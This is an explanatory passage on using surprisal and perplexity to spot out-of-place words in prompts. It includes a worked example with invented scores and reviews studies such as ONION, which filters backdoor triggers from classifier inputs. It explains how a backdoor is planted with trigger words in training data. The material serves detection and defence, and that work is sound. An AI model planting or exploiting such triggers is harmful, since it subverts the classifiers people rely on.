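GLTR's task is the closest to inspecting a prompt, because its readers had to judge where a text came from. But they were looking for a shortage of surprising words across a whole text, while someone inspecting a prompt usually looks for a cluster of them. The code and medical studies concerned correctness, which surprisal doesn't measure, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about whether a heat map helps people find a misplaced sentence.

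The ways people used the highlights are more likely to carry over. One programmer ignored the probability-based highlights because there were too many of them. The medical study suggests the opposite danger, that readers may treat unmarked text as safe. Someone screening emails could then overlook a fluent instruction with low surprisal.

A direct test could show people ordinary prompts, some with a misplaced sentence, in a randomly assigned format: plain text, a heat map or a sparkline. It should also include normal prompts with rare names and program code, to measure how often annotation makes people suspect harmless text.

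### How a peak can mislead

A peak in surprisal is easy to explain after the fact. Suppose an email says "Please send the invoice to Marguerite by noon" and the name has high surprisal. A reader looking for fraud may suspect the recipient, while one looking for typing errors may suspect the spelling. But the model may just have had no way to predict the name.

A surprisal peak may fall on a different word from the one that causes it. In "She tuned the piano with a spanner and then drove it to work", the surprising words are "spanner" and "drove". "Piano" is likely after "tuned the", but it makes the other two odd. Changing it to "car" would probably remove both peaks.

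People tend to accept evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias), and annotation doesn't necessarily correct this. In Reif and colleagues' *What's the Difference?* (2025), participants compared two groups of model outputs, with and without a list of token patterns that distinguished the groups. The patterns helped participants find significantly more of the true differences but only slightly reduced the number of false ones. The paper also describes earlier work in which people revising prompts drew general conclusions from single outputs.

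### Testing an explanation with minimal pairs

*Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (Prins, Punzo and colleagues, 2026) used minimal pairs, texts that differ in only one or a few words, to test whether differences in perplexity come from the words that should cause them.

Each prompt contained both sentences of a pair. For example, one prompt labelled "Katherine can't help herself" grammatical and "Katherine can't help himself" ungrammatical, while another swapped the sentences. A model that handles the contrast correctly should give the first prompt a lower perplexity. If it does so for the expected reason, most of the difference should occur at "herself" and "himself", which the paper calls the pivotal tokens.

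The study tested four open base models: Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B. The pairs covered pronouns, ambiguity, stereotypes and nouns that can't perform the action in the sentence, as in "respected by some picture". A control test placed one real word among nonsense words. Each test had 250 to 2,097 items.

For every token, the researchers calculated the inverse of its probability, which is the perplexity of that single token. They matched the tokens of the two prompts and calculated

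pivotal share = sum of absolute differences at the pivotal tokens / sum of absolute differences at all tokens

In the control test, the real word accounted for most of the difference, as expected. In the other tests, accuracy did not correlate with the pivotal share. The models were highly accurate on pronouns and ambiguous sentences even though their differences in perplexity did not follow the expected pattern.

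A second measure takes the average share of a pivotal token, counting its direction, and subtracts the median share of all tokens. By this measure, the pivotal tokens accounted for at most about 50% of the difference in the pronoun, noun and stereotype tests. Full stops accounted for some of the rest. For ambiguous sentences, the pivotal tokens sometimes accounted for all of the difference, although the paper's abstract states that they never do.

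The 50% limit may come largely from the formula. Those three tests have two pivotal words per pair, so the average share per pivotal word is only 50% even if the two words together explain the whole difference. If six tokens account for 60%, 30%, 4%, 4%, 2% and 0% of a difference, all in the expected direction, and the first two are pivotal, the first measure gives 90%. The second gives 41%, which is the pivotal words' average of 45% minus the median of 4%. The lack of correlation with the first measure is therefore better evidence than the 50% limit that a correct overall result can have unexpected sources.

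Both measures also give most weight to very improbable tokens. If a probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its inverse rises by 1,000 but surprisal by only 1 bit. If it falls from 0.5 to 0.05, its inverse rises by 18 and surprisal by 3.3 bits. Prins and colleagues chose the inverse to bring out extreme values. Surprisal is more convenient for inspecting a prompt, because the changes at individual tokens add up to the change for the whole text.

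### Inspecting a prompt step by step

The same approach can test a suspicion about a prompt. Suppose that a user sends this request to an assistant:

> Please shorten this notice for residents. The lift will not run on Tuesday. Mr Okonkwo will replace the cable. Walruses sleep on drifting ice. Please use the stairs until Wednesday.

Start by annotating the prompt and writing down which words seem out of place. The third column of the table gives invented surprisals for each sentence, and the other columns show what happens after three changes:

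| Sentence | Tokens | Original (bits) | Without the walruses | Without the lift | With "Smith" for "Okonkwo" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please shorten this notice … | 7 | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| The lift will not run … | 8 | 24 | 24 | – | 24 |
| Mr Okonkwo will replace … | 9 | 45 | 45 | 49 | 24 |
| Walruses sleep … | 8 | 56 | – | 56 | 56 |
| Please use the stairs … | 7 | 28 | 21 | 32 | 28 |
| Average per token | | 4.8 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

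If the three tokens of "Okonkwo" total 27 bits, the name could easily be the most surprising word in the prompt. The sentence about walruses has the highest average surprisal, at 7 bits per token.

The next step is to compare the prompt with similar normal texts, using the same scoring model and surrounding template. A few hundred genuine notices are a much better reference than encyclopedia articles. If surnames in those notices often have a surprisal of 20 to 30 bits, "Okonkwo" is unremarkable. If hardly any sentence in them averages 7 bits per token, the sentence about walruses is worth examining.

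The next step is to delete the suspect words and score the prompt again. Deleting the walruses lowers the average to 4.0 bits and the total surprisal of the sentence about the stairs by 7 bits. Any deletion changes the average, so it helps to delete an ordinary sentence as a control. Deleting the sentence about the lift raises the average to 5.5 bits, because the cable and the stairs then have less context.

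Replacing words is often more informative than deleting them. Changing "Okonkwo" to "Smith" removes 21 bits, all from that sentence, which now has seven tokens. The name was rare but didn't make the rest of the notice harder to predict. Replacing the sentence about walruses with "The work should take four hours" tests whether any extra sentence would have had the same effect. If the new sentence totals only 21 bits and the one about the stairs still falls to 21, the content of the walrus sentence was the cause.

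Another useful check is to move the suspect sentence into a text where it would fit. If its surprisal is only 24 bits in an article about Arctic animals, the model can predict such sentences well in the right context. The sentence is then out of place in the notice, but there is no sign that it is unfamiliar to the model.

Finally, readers can repeat the test with a second model, preferably from another developer, and compare total bits per sentence, since the two models may split the words differently. If a peak disappears, that suggests a gap in the first model's training. A peak that remains is stronger evidence, though the models may share some gaps because developers train on much of the same web text.

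These steps can show which words raised the surprisal, but not why someone wrote them. The mention of walruses could be a pasting mistake, a joke or a test of whether anyone reads the notices. To find out, the reader has to check where the text came from.

### Deleting one word at a time

*ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) automates the deletion step to protect text classifiers from backdoors. An attacker creates a backdoor by adding training examples that teach the classifier to give a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. The trigger is often a word or sentence that doesn't fit the surrounding text.

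ONION removes each word in turn and measures how much GPT-2's perplexity falls:

score(word) = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word

It then deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold before the classifier processes the text. For "The soup was warm lantern and filling", invented values might be:

| Word removed | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 120 | – |
| soup | 105 | 15 |
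| warm | 130 | −10 |
| lantern | 35 | 85 |

With a threshold of 50, ONION would delete only "lantern". Unlike surprisal, this score includes the word's effect on the words after it. Scoring a text takes one perplexity calculation for the whole text and another for each word.

Ordinary text dilutes this score, as it dilutes the perplexity of a whole prompt. Suppose that an odd word has a surprisal of 14 bits, the other tokens have 4 bits each, and removing the word doesn't change theirs. Removing it lowers the perplexity of a ten-token text from 32 to 16, but that of a 100-token text only from 17.1 to 16. Total surprisal would fall by 14 bits in both cases.

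Qi and colleagues tested ONION against five kinds of attack on classifiers of film reviews, offensive tweets and news. On average, the share of successful attacks fell by 56 percentage points, while accuracy on normal texts fell by about 1 point. In the nine tests where the trigger was a whole sentence, the share of successful attacks fell by an average of only 38 points, compared with 62 for triggers made of single words. This is probably partly because removing one word from an odd sentence leaves the rest in place.

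Against one attack on film reviews, ONION found 76% of the trigger words, but only 56% of the words it deleted from the attacked reviews were triggers. It also deleted at least one word from 29% of normal reviews. Most of these words were rare, as expected from a method based on GPT-2's probabilities.

The classifier correctly labelled about 90% of the normal reviews from which ONION removed no words and about 82% of those that lost some. Reviews with rare words may have been harder to classify even with every word left in. A classifier can often work without an occasional word, so false alarms that would annoy a person checking each highlighted word can be acceptable in ONION.

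Later work shows that the results depend on the threshold and the attack. *WeDef* (2022), which presents a different defence, chooses ONION's threshold using held-out labelled examples, which an operator may not have. *MSDT* (2022) describes a defence based on a masked language model, which predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) reports tests in which ONION greatly reduced the success of some attacks but barely affected others.

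### Uses on system traces, datasets and code

Surprisal can also reveal unusual behaviour in computer systems. Programs make system calls to ask the operating system for resources such as files or network connections. A recording of these calls is a sequence of events, so a language model can learn to predict it. In *Language Models for Novelty Detection in System Call Traces*, Fournier, Aloise and Costa (2023) trained models on known behaviour and used perplexity to find new behaviour.

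Some earlier methods checked whether each call was among the model's most probable predictions, which detects only single odd events. Others used the probability of the whole sequence, which falls as the sequence gets longer. For example, 1,000 ordinary calls at 0.5 bits each total 500 bits, while 100 unusual calls at 3 bits each total 300. Perplexity ranks the two sequences correctly, with 1.4 for the ordinary one and 8 for the unusual one.

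Fournier and colleagues collected traces of more than two million web requests, covering seven kinds of behaviour, including faulty settings and delays. The events in these traces included details such as the process name and the time since the previous call, which can reveal a delay even if the calls are normal. On most kinds of new behaviour, the method's AUROC and F-score were both above 95%.

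This is an easier setting than screening chatbot inputs, because the researchers chose the training data and knew which behaviour it contained. Even so, harmless changes such as a software update or a new type of user can produce unfamiliar sequences with high perplexity, so an engineer has to investigate the cause.

People who prepare datasets can search for odd words before training a model. Qi and colleagues adapted ONION to remove outlier words from the training examples so that a classifier wouldn't learn the backdoor. The same score could help an editor find stray words in a dataset, but deleting flagged words automatically could also remove rare names and technical terms that a model needs to learn.

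Uncertainty can help locate errors in generated code too. *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that tokens were more likely to be wrong at positions with high entropy. This is compatible with the disappointing results from highlighting in the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Even if errors are more common at uncertain positions, most uncertain tokens can still be correct, in which case a programmer who checks every highlighted token will spend much of the time on correct code.
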